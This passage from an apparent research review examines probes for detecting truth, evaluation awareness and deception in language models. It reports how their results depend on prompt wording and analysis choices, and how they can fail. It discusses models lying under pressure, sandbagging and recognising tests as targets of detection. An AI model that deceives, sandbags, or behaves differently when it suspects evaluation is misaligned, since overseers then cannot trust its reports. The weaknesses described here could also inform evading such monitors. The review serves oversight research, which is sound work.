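*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, February 2026) tested a wider range of methods on Llama 3.1 models. Besides CCS and principal components, it included prompting methods and easy-to-hard generalisation, which trains on labelled examples of an easy task in the hope that the result will work on a harder one. The easy-to-hard probe learned from statements about which of two numbers is larger.

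One test used maths problems with a correct and an incorrect solution. When the prompt added that a professor favoured one solution, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution mostly changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Cluster-norm did not appreciably improve results in the professor test. These results support the view that a distracting feature reduces accuracy more when the model represents it more strongly.

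Another test used political statements with separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, every method except one that combined many principal components gave answers that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. The easy-to-hard probe also had this problem, so labels from an easy task weren't enough to direct it to truth.

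Canavan and colleagues also varied the share of correct solutions in the training data. If every solution is correct, t is always +1 and st equals s, so subtracting the "Yes" and "No" averages removes the truth along with the answer word. As expected, CCS and principal components did much worse when all the training solutions were correct. The same reasoning predicts failure when all the solutions are incorrect, but there they did as well as usual or better, which Canavan and colleagues call surprising.

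In a test on sequences of computer commands, the methods had to rank safe sequences above malicious ones. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe on the 70-billion-parameter model exceeded an AUROC of 0.75, reaching 0.87. The same probe reached only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter model, even though it doesn't use the unbalanced data.

The last test mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method should give confident scores to the maths and middling ones to the opinions. Some methods ranked the maths solutions with an AUROC above 0.8, but all the unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods gave the opinions nearly as confident scores. Some methods may have been separating the two source datasets, whose texts look very different. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that this mixture is unrealistic. Combining methods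 helped in some tests but not reliably.

### The same text under 36 pairs of instructions

Researchers who know which condition each text belongs to don't have to rely on the strongest difference, but they still have to choose how to word the conditions. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) measured how much this wording matters for probes of evaluation awareness.

Noël wrote six framings that describe an evaluation and six that describe ordinary use, and paired each of the first six with each of the second, making 36 pairs. Both framings in a pair surrounded the same task texts, and the difference between their average hidden states gave one direction. Noël scored each direction on 400 separate prompts labelled as testing or real use. The score was the largest value of |AUROC − 0.5| across layers, so it ranges from 0 to 0.5.

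Two earlier studies disagreed about whether this score rises or falls with model size. The table shows scores for four Qwen2.5 models with three of the 36 combinations. All three use the same evaluation framing, in which human supervisors watch the session. The last column shows the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size.

| Ordinary-use framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation |
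|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher using the first framing would conclude that larger models are more aware of being tested, while one using the third would conclude the opposite. Of the 36 combinations, 21 gave positive correlations and 15 gave negative ones, and both published correlations fell within the range of these 36.

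A correlation over four models can easily be noise, so Noël calculated the trends for the 36 combinations separately on two halves of the test prompts. The two sets of trends had a correlation of 0.776, or 0.874 after correcting for the smaller number of prompts. The trends are therefore stable for these wordings and these four models, but they may have nothing to do with size, since the models could differ in other ways that interact with the wording.

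The directions also depended on the wording. Directions from the same combination but different task texts were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different combinations had an average cosine of 0.375, an angle of about 68 degrees, even though some of those combinations shared one of their two framings. Noël attributes 27.3% of the variance in direction to what all the combinations have in common, which implies a cosine of about 0.27 for combinations that share neither framing.

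High agreement across texts is therefore poor evidence that a direction represents the intended property. When the same two framings surround every text, the wording contributes nearly the same difference each time, and averaging over more texts doesn't remove it. In this experiment, a single text gave almost the same direction as the full set. Using only the last token gave similar cosines, 0.98 within a combination and 0.35 between combinations, so the main explanation isn't that Noël averaged hidden states over the whole prompt, including the framing words that differ between conditions.

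### Why more items cannot replace more wordings

Noël used generalizability theory, a method from psychological testing, to split the variation in scores into parts:

score = overall average + model + wording + items + model×wording + model×items + remainder

The items are the test prompts. The model part is how much the models' scores differ when averaged over wordings and items, and it accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the main design. The wording and items parts shift every model's score equally, so they don't affect which model ranks higher. The model×wording part does affect the ranking, because a wording can raise one model's score more than another's.

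Suppose model A scores 0.20 with one wording and 0.14 with another, while model B scores 0.15 and 0.19. More test items would make each score more precise, but A would still win with the first wording and B with the second. Averaged over both wordings, the models tie at 0.17.

The reliability of a ranking based on k wordings and n blocks of test items is

reliability = σ²_model / (σ²_model + σ²_model×wording / k + σ²_model×items / n + σ²_remainder / kn)

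A reliability of 1 means the averages would rank the models perfectly, and researchers often aim for 0.80. If we set σ²_model to 1, Noël's results imply about 46 for σ²_model×wording and 3.4 for σ²_model×items. With one wording and unlimited items, the reliability is at most 1/(1 + 46) = 0.021, barely above the 0.018 that Noël estimates for a study with one wording and one sample of items. With unlimited wordings and the study's four blocks of items, it is 1/(1 + 3.4/4) = 0.54. More items would then raise the reliability by reducing the largest remaining source of error.

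The number of wordings needed depends on how much the models really differ. Noël estimates that about 9 would be enough for a reliability of 0.80 if the true differences were as large as the differences in published scores. In this study, the four models' scores, averaged over all the wordings, spanned only 0.023, compared with 0.102 in the published results.

Combinations that share framings also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. The 36 combinations came from only 12 framings, and those that share a framing tend to give related results. The reliability of their average is 0.257 after accounting for the shared framings, compared with 0.629 if all 36 are wrongly treated as independent.

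Decisions that papers rarely report also had a large effect. Noël wrote 12 versions of the analysis that all fit the published descriptions but differed in details such as which layers to search, which tokens to drop and how to encode line breaks. When the design included these versions, they accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other component.

### Directions with no information about evaluation

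A score of zero isn't the right baseline here. The score ignores the direction's sign and takes the best of many layers, so even a meaningless direction will score above zero. Noël measured how far above by adapting Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. For one of the two published methods, he randomly reversed the sign of each paired difference before averaging:

control direction = (1/n) Σ sᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ), where each sᵢ is +1 or −1 at random

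Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the hidden states for the two members of pair i. The control uses the same prompts and calculations but removes any consistent contrast between evaluation and ordinary use.

The average control scored 70% to 116% of the published result, depending on the model and on which of two prompt formats Noël used. The format alone changed the conclusion for individual models. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the published score was 0.211, while the average control scored 0.148 with one format, about two standard deviations lower, and 0.206 with the other. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score of 0.190 was below the control average with both formats.

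The format of the test prompts helps explain why meaningless directions score so well. The testing examples are multiple-choice questions and the real-use examples are users' requests, so a bag-of-words classifier separates them with an AUROC of 0.993. Many directions in the hidden states will capture some part of such a large difference. A high control score therefore removes most of the support that the published score would otherwise give to the claim that the real direction carries information about evaluation. The claim could still be true, because two directions can reach the same score for different reasons.

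Noël's figure of 0.8% for the share due to the model comes from four models in one family. It could be small because the method measures evaluation awareness badly, or because those models hardly differ in it. When Noël repeated the design on two other families, the share was 2.3% to 3.2% for Qwen3 and 13.1% for OLMo-2. Both families again had positive and negative trends, but most were positive (67% and 83% of the combinations). The framings were also written for the experiment and aren't a random sample of what researchers use, so the share due to wording would change with a different set.

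The format of the test prompts could also explain some of the sensitivity to wording, if some framings happen to give directions that align better with multiple-choice questions. One published result held up fairly well when Noël corrected for choosing the best layer. The correlation between score and model size over 15 models fell only from 0.600 to 0.561, although he couldn't run the control with random signs on those models. His results concern what a score from one wording can establish, and he doesn't claim that models fail to represent being tested.

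### Targeted instructions for deception probes

Natarajan and colleagues found a similar dependence on wording in deception probes but used it to improve detection. For their training data, they gave Gemma-2-9B-IT the same factual statement after an honest instruction and after a deceptive one. They averaged the hidden states over the statement but left out its last five tokens, so that the probe would get little information about whether the statement was true.

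One study trained 2,000 probes, varying the instruction pair, layer, set of facts and choice of tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the tokens. These shares depend on the options compared, which included only three layers.

The researchers then wrote pairs for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. They tested the probes on ten datasets of Gemma's own responses. The table compares AUROCs for a general pair, about pretending to be an honest or deceptive person, with those for the targeted pair that did best on each dataset.

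| Test dataset | General pair | Best targeted pair |
|---|---|---|
| MASK, lies about known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| MASK, repeating a lie when challenged | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Persuading a user of a false claim | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Average of all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The average gain of 0.108 is probably too high an estimate for new data, because Natarajan and colleagues chose the best pair using the same datasets on which they reported its score. If 16 independent probes all had a true AUROC of 0.5, no better than guessing, the best would still score about 0.57 by chance on the MASK dataset of known facts and about 0.64 on the smallest dataset, which has 27 honest and 27 deceptive responses. The actual probes are correlated, which reduces this effect, and chance can't explain the gain of 0.323 on the smallest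 dataset. But the general probe scored 0.374 there, so it mostly ranked responses the wrong way round. Reversing its scores would give 0.626, so much of the gain comes from correcting the direction of the ranking.

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the instructions capture different kinds of deceptive intent, and some evidence supports this. The pair about lying under pressure did best on MASK, a dataset where models lie under pressure, and pairs about concealment did well on sandbagging. The probes' scores also formed groups. Scores for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.97, while seven control pairs about behaviour such as joking and role-play formed their own group. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) describes the work as evidence that kinds of deception can have different representations,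 some of which overlap heavily.

However, the large effect of the instructions doesn't by itself show that the probes detect intent. A probe that detected traces of particular words in the instructions would also depend much more on the instructions than on the facts. In one example, when a model playing a company spokesman told the truth, the general probe flagged the response as deceptive, but the probe for overt lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the overt-lie probe may respond more to whether a statement is correct. They also acknowledge that the targeted pairs may work for reasons unrelated to the kind of deception they describe.

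The improvement is therefore better described as selection among several signals than as a more accurate measurement of one property called deception. Selection is reasonable for a detector if labelled examples are available to show which signal works. Kumar similarly suggests that a probe trained on instructions could be useful for flagging that a model is operating under deceptive instructions, even if it can't detect whether the model lied. But a pair that suits one dataset may not suit another, and there are no labelled examples for choosing a pair to detect a kind of deception that nobody has seen yet.
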